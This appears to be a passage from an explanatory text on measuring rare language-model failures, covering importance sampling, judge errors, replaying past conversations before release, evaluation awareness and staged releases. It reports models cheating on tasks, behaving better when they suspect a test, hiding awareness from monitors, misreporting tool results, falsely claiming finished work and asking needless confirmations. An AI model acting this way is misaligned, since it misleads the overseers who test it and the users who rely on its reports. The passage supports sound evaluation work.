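Importance sampling reduces the number of answers a tester needs for a single question. She makes an altered copy of the model that invents cases more often and collects answers from the copy. She then gives each failure a weight, to correct for how much more likely the copy was to write it. Let p(x) be the chance that the original model writes answer x, q(x) the chance that the copy writes it, and h(x) 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate from k answers is

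failure rate ≈ (1/k) × the sum of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

She can calculate p(x) and q(x) exactly by multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to the answer's tokens.

Suppose that, for one question, the model can invent only two cases, Hartley and Moss. It writes Hartley in eight of every 100,000 answers and Moss in two, so its failure rate is one in 10,000. The altered copy writes Hartley in 16% of answers and Moss in 4%. In 1,000 answers from the copy, the tester finds about 160 Hartleys and 40 Mosses. Each Hartley has a weight of 0.00008/0.16, or 0.0005, and each Moss has the same weight, 0.00002/0.04. Her estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the model's true failure rate. With 1,000 answers from the original model, she would have had a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all.

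Now suppose the copy writes Hartley in 20% of answers but Moss only once in a million. In 1,000 answers, the tester will almost certainly see about 200 Hartleys and no Moss, and her estimate will be 20% too low. But one time in 1,000 she will see a Moss, with a weight of 20, and her estimate will be about 200 times too high. The estimates are still right on average, but that is little help to a tester who makes only one.

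Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. It is hard to detect because the weights of the failures the tester has seen can look steady even when the copy rarely or never produces another kind of failure.

Angell and colleagues made their copies by shifting the models' internal activity towards the unwanted behavior. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Trying each request only once can miss differences between models as well as failures. On the first try, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. Over 10,000 tries, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen.

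Angell and colleagues also used the method on failures closer to invented cases. They gave two models 20 innocent but leading questions that might get them to make things up, and another 20 that might get them to flatter the user. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

They checked their estimates for harmful requests against 10,000 plain samples, leaving out requests where those samples contained no failure. This check is good evidence for estimates down to roughly one in 10,000, but it can't confirm the lowest ones, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

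Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose true probability they could calculate separately, such as whether a particular token appears in the output. They estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events in two small models, some as rare as one in a billion. For token events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to train the copy. For a typical event of this kind, 95% of the estimates made from 128 answers each were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This accuracy is impressive for such rare events, but a token is much easier to recognise than a misleading legal argument.

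A tester can also estimate rare failures without altering the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers with the original model and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy answers in the small, risky groups and drop some from the large, safe ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, an unfinished answer that has begun to describe a "little-known ruling" might get ten continuations, each with a tenth of its weight.

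With 1,024 answers for each of three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, their best version's estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. This is weaker evidence than it looks because even the rarest of the three failures occurred about once in 400 answers, and its reference figure came from only about 25 failures. The improvement was modest on a much rarer event, about one in 80,000, where the best version needed roughly half as many answers as plain sampling.

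Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when a tester changes her definition of failure. She may build a copy that invents cases, then decide that misquoting a real case is just as bad, although the copy rarely does that. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition after collecting the answers, the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low. Three of the four versions of Liu and colleagues' method were off by no more than about 2%.

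### Looking for questions that fail

The tester can also concentrate on the kinds of questions that produce failures. Suppose she builds questions from the template "Find a case from [country] about [subject] from the [decade]", and suppose the model invents a case for 10% of questions about Malta in the 1950s and for no others. If those questions are one in 1,000 of the total, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000.

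Kim and colleagues' method would start with a random batch of questions. The tester notes which ones the model fails, makes the countries, subjects and decades in those questions more likely in the next batch, and repeats this for ten rounds. Suppose that by the end half of her questions are about Malta in the 1950s and half are random, and that she finds about 50 failures in 1,000 questions. She has asked about Malta in the 1950s about 500 times as often as normal, so she counts each failure as 1/500 of a failure. Her estimate of the normal failure rate is therefore (50 ÷ 500) ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. This again uses importance sampling, but on questions instead of answers. Keeping some questions random ensures that no kind of question disappears from the test.

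Kim and colleagues tried this with three small models on school mathematics problems, using about 100,000 versions of each of nine templates. The errors were heavily concentrated on particular numbers. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors on a problem about juggling balls occurred when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. The method also separated models that look identical on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math failed 0.061% of the time.

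The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling, but most reductions in the study were less than tenfold. The largest was for one model on one template, when the researchers took the majority answer from 16 tries. With four tries, the reduction for the same model and template was a factor of 1.06. Taking the majority answer removes random errors and leaves those the model makes nearly every time, which this method is good at finding. Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective when users ask only once, as most do.

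It also needs some failures to start with. If the first batch contains none, the tester has no reason to favour one question over another and must keep sampling at random. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template that produced too few failures to measure.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, looks for failures without trying to measure how common they are. People or other models write prompts meant to make the model fail, and keep adjusting the ones that come closest. Suppose such a search turns up a string of 40 unrelated words that always makes the model invent a case, and one use in a billion contains that string. Meanwhile, a plain question about shipping law accounts for 1% of the firm's uses and produces an invented case once in 1,000 tries. The string adds one in a billion to the firm's failure rate, and the plain question adds one in 100,000, which is 10,000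 times as much. To get a rate, the tester needs to know how often a prompt fails and how often people send it, but she learns only the first from the search.

Jones and colleagues make a similar point and add that a search may miss failures because it varies the wrong part of the prompt or stops at a local optimum. So a search that finds no failures doesn't give a zero-failure bound, because that bound requires trials drawn from ordinary use.

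Red teaming is still worth doing. A single example of a severe enough failure can justify a fix, however rare the failure is. Attackers also search for failures, and if someone can gain by getting a false invoice past the model, it hardly matters how rarely an honest invoice would cause the same mistake.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
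| Forecasting from the worst prompts | Test prompts that resemble real ones, and an elicitation probability for each | Those caused by kinds of prompt that the test left out |
| Importance sampling with an altered copy | Access to the model's weights, and examples of the failure or some other signal to guide the changes | Those that the copy seldom produces |
| Sampling failure-prone questions | Questions she can vary systematically, and some failures to start from | Those scattered at random, or caused by something she didn't vary |
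| Adversarial testing | A person or program to search | Those outside the area searched |

A firm that buys access to a model over the internet usually can't alter it, so importance sampling with an altered copy is mainly for developers and people who run open-weight models. The firm could more easily vary its own questions, which requires only the model's answers.

Whichever method it uses, the firm also has to know what its employees will ask. A developer can learn this from past conversations, although *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's version of this approach loses resolution when events are rare enough.

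*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from very small models. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. For the rarest outputs, methods that searched for inputs that produce them often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which is easy to mistake for good news. Another method never returned zero but tended to overestimate. It could still score best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, but a less biased method usually did better when the penalties were about equal.

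Underestimating the failure rate costs the firm far more than overestimating it. In the earlier example, a bad failure costs $50,000 and a check costs $1. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the firm thinks it is one in 100,000, it will stop checking and lose $3 million a year. If the true rate is one in 100,000 and the firm thinks it is one in 10,000, it will check everything and waste $600,000. At these prices, the firm should prefer an estimation method that errs on the high side.

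### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

All of these methods need a judge to decide which answers are failures, and with thousands of answers, the judge is usually another language model. Suppose the judge catches 90% of invented cases and wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. If the model being tested invents a case once in 10,000 answers, a million answers contain 100 invented cases. The judge flags 90 of those and about 1,000 good answers, so the measured failure rate is about 11 times the true rate.

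Pinterest has the same problem when it measures what share of the content its users see breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false alarms. When violations are this rare, false alarms distort the measured rate much more than missed violations do.

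If the tester knows how often the judge errs, she can correct for it. Let r be the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example, the measured rate is 0.109%, f is 0.1% and r is 90%, so the estimator gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. If the tester believes f is 0.09%, she gets about one in 4,700, more than twice the true rate. If she believes it is 0.11%, she gets a negative number. To know f even this well, she would need people to read about 100,000 good answers, enough for the judge to make about 100 false alarms.

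Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports on a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of the judge's false alarms used only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the result. If the firm will accept one invented case in 10,000 answers, the model passes if this judge flags no more than 0.109% of them. But a model that never invented a case would still have 0.1% of its answers flagged, so the decision depends on a difference of 0.009 percentage points. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), evaluations typically report the judge's raw figure without a confidence interval.

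False alarms affect each method differently. In the forecasting example, they would lead the tester to overestimate failures in the test but underestimate those in later use. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the answers to every question doubles the measured failure rate of the worst question and multiplies that of the tenth worst by 11. This brings the ten scores much closer together, so the line rises more slowly and the forecast for 100,000 questions drops from 2.1% to about 0.5%.

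In the importance-sampling example, the 200 invented cases have a combined weight of 0.1. The altered copy writes good answers slightly less often than the original, so each good answer has a weight of about 1.25. If one good answer is mistaken for a failure, that false alarm adds more than 12 times as much to the estimate as all the real failures together. The copy's 1,000 answers include about 800 good ones, so there is a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

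A search for failing prompts can find the judge's mistakes instead of the model's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 samples and found that, under adversarial testing, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Much of the apparent success of some popular attacks came from judges wrongly flagging responses as unsafe.

A person can catch false alarms with fairly little work by reading the answers the judge has flagged. In the importance-sampling example there are about 180 of these, and she should start with any that have a large weight. When their figures jump, Dobi and colleagues similarly send human experts the flagged items that most influence the result.

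Missed failures are harder to deal with, because finding them means reading the answers that the judge passed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 answers with human labels. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three small general-purpose models caught 6%, 17% and 65%. When those three flagged an answer, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, so a tester who read only the flagged answers would have thought the judges were working well.

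*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, its automatic quality gate flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover the true defect rate from zero flags. Part of the problem was how the gate used the judging model's output. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so those notes could not stop a release.

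The firm could detect invented cases without a judging model by having ordinary software look up each citation in a legal database, which would be cheap and nearly free of errors.

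## Replaying past conversations with a model before its release

A tester who wants to estimate how often a model will invent court cases needs questions like those people will ask it. Most firms have to guess at these, but a company that runs a popular chatbot has millions on record. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs it on past users' conversations to estimate how it will behave in use, a method called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what users later encountered.

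### The five steps

The researchers first pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT to work out the interest on a loan, got an answer, and then asked what three banks were charging. If the researchers pick the question about the banks, they delete only the old model's reply to it.

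Next, the new model writes that missing reply. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add what it finds to their list. In the fourth step, another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades every reply using a fixed set of instructions for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

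Few tests include anything like that last step. A benchmark score is not a prediction of how a model will behave in use, so what happens after release can't prove it wrong.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations, from August 2025 to March 2026, between four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The researchers left out business accounts, other companies' software, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with crimes, and most of the rest cover deceptive or unhelpful conduct, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done.

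### How good the forecasts were

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
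| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for invented tool results is impressive because the rate tripled, almost exactly as the replay predicted. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, which covered three releases.

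Williams and colleagues compared the replay with a test that OpenAI already used before launches, made up of real prompts that had caused misbehavior. The test covers nine categories of harmful content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction in 12 of the 13, and the older test in seven. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where it recorded no failures for any of the models and so couldn't predict a direction. Without those three comparisons, the replay was right in nine of ten and the older test in seven. In the 14 comparisons where the rate changed less, the older test was right nine times and the replay eight.

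Instead of replaying conversations, a developer could assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replay came closer to the actual rate than this assumption did in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The replay did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

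The developer does know which changes the replay forecasts. In eight categories, it forecast that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2's real rate. The rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, made-up facts and calculator hacking), the replay forecast a fall but the rate rose. Five forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the worse direction for a firm that loses far more by underestimating failures than by overestimating them.

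The forecast was by far the least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 17 cases per million replies, but there were 352. This misbehavior seems fairly harmless, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of that size limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

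The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence a little. The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the replay and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The original forecasts did not beat the older test or the assumption of no change by a statistically significant margin. The revised forecasts clearly beat the older test at first, but the researchers then found a mistake that had made that test look worse than it was. After they corrected it, the replay was closer than the older test in six of nine categories, a result they describe as not confirmatory.

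All these rates also depend on the grader. If it misses half of the invented tool results before the release, it probably misses half of them afterwards too, so the forecast will match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the questions were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay. They compared this with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations to see how much the change in people's questions mattered. The largest errors came mostly from the replay. If it had imitated real use perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

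The researchers mainly suspect that they ran the model through different software from the live product, and they have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem because what a model does after a web search depends on what the search returns, which may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might delete or leak something during a test meant to check for that behavior.

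Their solution is to have another model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used a coding agent. The imitating model could see the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time and a database of past tool results, and had read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real sessions from imitations. It picked the imitation as the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

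That is a large improvement, though GPT-5.4 was both the imitator and the judge, and a different judge might detect things that it misses. The researchers also used only sessions for which they had the complete code, which are presumably the easiest to imitate. Imitation is still appealing for cases like the deleted PocketOS database, because if an agent finds a powerful token and uses it on an imitated hosting service, the researchers learn about it without anyone losing data.

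Less evidence supports the audit for new kinds of misbehavior. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later audited a replay for that model, they found it. It was the only new kind of misbehavior that they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common. The audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. If the audit never misses a kind of misbehavior that occurs ten times in the sample, that result rules out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 replies.

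### What is too rare to appear

OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The table applies that limit to a billion messages, which users of language models send in less than a day.

| Failure rate | Failures in a billion messages | Chance of at least one in 200,000 replayed messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | over 99.9% |
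| 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 100 | 2% |

One kind of failure just below OpenAI's limit could therefore happen almost 5,000 times in a billion messages without the replay measuring it, and there may be many such kinds. Even if 200,000 replayed replies contain no failures, the zero-failure bound allows a rate as high as one in 67,000, or 15,000 failures in a billion messages.

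The failure in the earlier examples, which occurs once in 10,000 uses, is well above the limit. A replay of 200,000 messages would find about 20 cases, provided the grader recognised them. The method is therefore useful for failures that are too rare for an ordinary user to see but common enough to measure directly. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the bias, much as importance sampling does, and they still recommend adversarial testing.

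### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer before its release than it turns out to be.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behavior a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat, sometimes adding a line that said it was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but anyone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would have seen about a fifth of the cheating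 that occurred without it.

Researchers have also changed models internally to make them less suspicious of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes how Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

But awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. An agent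 that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might, for example, push past a warning that it would otherwise respect. Testers therefore can't simply assume that the real failure rate is somewhat higher than the one they measured.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 was aware of being tested. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as coming from a test or not. Monitoring models also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test and, separately, for any mention of how it might be overseen or graded.

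| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model calls the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions being in a safety test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 27% |
| The reasoning considers oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The copy identified the ordinary tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

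Replayed conversations prompted slightly less suspicion of a test than real ones. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply attributes this to tools, since tool errors and other surprises seem to make a model suspect a test. If so, the low rates of suspicion are partly due to the same unrealistic tools that may have made some of the forecasts less accurate.

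Newer models seem to be more aware of being tested. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse. The objection is fair, because without that information the 43% figure shows only that the audit results are uncertain.

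A model's written reasoning may also understate how often it recognizes a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. More recently, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehavior seem to be weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

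All this makes replay more attractive, but the evidence that models mistake replayed conversations for real ones comes mostly from GPT-5.2, which is a year old. A model more inclined to classify conversations as tests might detect a replay from news that is months out of date or from earlier replies that aren't in its own style.

### Replays by outsiders

OpenAI won't give outside evaluators its users' conversations, but some conversations are public. WildChat contains a million chats from 2023 and 2024 by users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with three newer models. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Forecasts from the public chats about which of two models would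 misbehave more were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is better than one might expect from chats that are two to three years old, many of them very short. In about 3% of the sample that Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, the user only said hello. The old chats were of little use for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as misreporting a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Across the five models studied, prediction errors for those categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. These failures matter most to people who have stopped checking an agent's work.

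Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding that reasoning from the grader increased the average error across all categories of misaligned conduct, as opposed to harmful content, only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect from a confident answer alone.

Companies can't share private conversations with one another, but outsiders can compare companies using public chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 chats with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for misbehavior. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages elaborate scenarios to provoke dangerous behavior. The two methods ranked the models in the same order in 53 of 55 pairs.

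Petri's overall scores and the replay results may both mostly reflect common failings such as hallucination, an explanation Sheahan and Carroll also consider. This seems at least as likely as the explanation that ordinary chats reveal which models are dangerous, because 10,000 chats can't show much about failures rarer than about one in 3,000. The grader was also an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's models were among those it judged, although using a different OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking.

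### Replays by firms with their own records

A firm that keeps its own records may be in a better position than an outside evaluator. It can test a new model before its employees switch to it, though not before the public release. Suppose the office manager's firm has 30,000 past invoices and the amounts it entered and paid. It gives all the invoices to the new version, and ordinary software compares the new entries with the old ones. If 1% differ, someone has to read 300 differences, which costs $300 at $1 each.

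About 30 of the invoices are in a foreign currency. If the new version misreads one in ten of those, the replay has a 96% chance of including at least one error. The firm could also replay every foreign-currency invoice it has ever received. It couldn't do this with a public collection of chats, and OpenAI's own replays left out attachments.

The comparison with past entries avoids most of the trouble with graders, but it depends on the entries being right. If the old model misread an invoice without anyone noticing and the new one misreads it the same way, the software will report no difference. Models often fail on the same inputs, so the firm should have someone check a random sample of the matching entries against the invoices. Since OpenAI's study excluded business accounts and other companies' software, its accuracy figures may not apply to a replay like this.

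### What one reply leaves out

OpenAI's replay stops after the new model's next reply. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That may well be true of chats, where most of the tracked misbehavior fits in a single reply, but it is less reassuring about agents. Summer Yue's agent went wrong when a long session forced its software to shorten the earlier text, and replaying one reply from a short session would not have shown that. In an account of safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI writes that an evaluation should match the length of real tasks.

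The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model. If the new model would have responded differently three turns before, the user might never have sent the message that the replay starts from. People also use a better model for different work. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do, such as a new set of tools.

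A replay also measures only the model's behavior, not how users respond to it. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented a tool's results in about 207 of every 100,000 replies, but the harm depends on how many users noticed. If the new model seems better in everyday use, its users will probably check its replies less than the people in the old conversations did, so the same failure rate could do more harm.

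## Releasing a model in stages

A developer can find out how people respond to a new model only by letting some of them use it. In a staged release, the developer limits the risk by giving the model to a growing share of users and deciding at each step whether to continue or withdraw it. A cautious developer begins with shadow operation, in which the model works on real cases and software records its outputs, but nobody acts on them.

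Suppose the office manager's firm is considering a new model for its invoices. In the first month, clerks enter every invoice by hand while the model enters the same invoices in a separate file. In the second month, the firm pays 5% of its suppliers from the model's entries, and later it pays all of them that way. The firm decides in advance to return to the old system if two payments go to a wrong account.

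| Step | What it can reveal | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Errors on the firm's own cases, missing data, slow responses | Nobody, as long as the outputs stay out of use |
| A small share of users | How people act on the outputs, and what they report | Those users and the people their work affects |
| Wider release | Rarer failures, and faults that appear only under heavy use | Anyone who uses the model or depends on its work |
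| Withdrawal | Whether the old way of working is still available | People the failure has already reached |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow operation for high-risk uses in medicine and research. It recommends a limited release, with stopping criteria set in advance, where a model directly influences what users do. Online services often start with 1% of traffic and sometimes 0.1%, according to tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026). Shadow operation roughly doubles the cost of running the models, because the old and new models both process every request.

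Shadow operation makes errors easy to notice. The clerks do the work themselves without seeing the model's entries, so most of its errors show up as differences between the two files. Shadow operation is less useful for agents, because if an agent proposes to delete a file and nobody deletes it, the firm can't see what the agent would have done next.

A silent trial can also show that a model's test results don't apply to current cases. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants, which was not a language model. In earlier tests, when given one infant with a blockage and one without, it ranked the infant with the blockage as more likely to have one 90% of the time. On new patients it did so 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, but no doctor saw the bad predictions. The patients' ages and the image format had changed, among other things. After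 the researchers corrected for this, the figure rose to between 85% and 91%.

### How long a stage has to last

If a failure occurs in a share p of uses, and somebody notices an occurrence with probability q, then each use has a probability of p × q of producing a noticed failure. By the same reasoning as for the zero-failure bound, the number of uses needed for a 95% chance of noticing at least one is about

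n = 3 / (p × q)

The table applies this to a stage with 100,000 uses a day.

| Failure rate p | Share noticed q | Uses needed | Time | Average number of failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | all | 300,000 | 3 days | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 3 million | 30 days | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 30 million | 300 days | 300 |
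| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 30 million | 300 days | 30 |

The firm with 200 employees, which uses a model a million times a year, would take three years to reach the 3 million uses in the third row. Only a developer or a very large customer can complete that stage in a month.

The number of failures in the last column depends on q but not on p or the size of the stage, so a smaller stage does not by itself reduce the harm done before somebody notices. If people notice one failure in ten, ten failures will occur on average up to and including the first one noticed, whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

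A small stage helps because reports take time to arrive. Suppose a service has 10 million uses a day, a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a report takes a week to reach the right engineer, and withdrawal takes another day. After a full release, the first ten failures occur within about two and a half hours, and another 800 occur during the eight-day delay. If the model receives only 1% of the traffic, the first ten failures take ten days to occur, but only eight more occur during the delay.

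A lower preset limit makes the developer more likely to catch a bad model, but also more likely to withdraw an acceptable one. Suppose the developer can accept one failure in a million uses but not one in 100,000, and people notice and report a tenth of failures. If it withdraws the model after one report within 3 million uses, it has a 95% chance of withdrawing a model that fails once in 100,000 uses and a 26% chance of withdrawing one that fails once in a million. If it waits for two reports, these chances fall to 80% and 4%. When failures are severe, withdrawing after one report is probably better, since the developer can investigate a false alarm and restart the release.

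Staging also allows avoidable failures when the new model is safer than the old one. If the old model fails once in 10,000 uses and the new one once in 100,000, keeping 99% of the same service's traffic on the old model for 30 days causes about 27,000 failures that an immediate release would have prevented. A developer can't know in advance that the new model is safer, but one with good evidence that it is should move faster.

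### Eighty questions at a Singapore hospital

*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes shadow operation at Singapore General Hospital. The chatbot ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the text of 35 hospital guidelines on preparing patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors treated patients as usual and could ask the chatbot a question only after making their own decision.

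The chatbot answered 78 of the researchers' 80 questions correctly. They then asked every question twice more, and it answered 75 correctly all three times. It got one question wrong every time, advising that a patient stop taking empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, one day before surgery instead of three. Taking the drug too close to surgery can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The hospital's guideline covered this family of drugs, but its only example was a different drug. After the researchers added empagliflozin to the guideline, the chatbot gave the right answer all three times.

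The trial therefore found and fixed a potentially serious error before it could harm any patient. But 80 questions is a small sample, and asking each one three times doesn't make it 240 separate cases. A kind of error that never appeared among the 80 could still affect up to 3.7% of questions. Singapore General Hospital says the clinic sees about 25,000 patients a year, so at that rate, one question per patient would produce more than 900 wrong answers a year. The clinicians also chose the questions, and may have left out cases where they felt sure but were wrong.

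The hospital began introducing the chatbot in December 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI chatbot to help SGH save money, time with pre-surgery assessments* (2025). In the shadow trial, two junior doctors had judged that 95% of its answers would help them decide better or faster. A later randomised trial of doctors using the chatbot, *Clinical and economic impact of a large language model in perioperative medicine*, found no significant overall reduction in documentation time, though the doctors saved time on moderately complex patients. Shadow operation can test a model's answers fairly well, but people can only guess at that stage how those answers would change their work.

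### A randomised release in Nairobi

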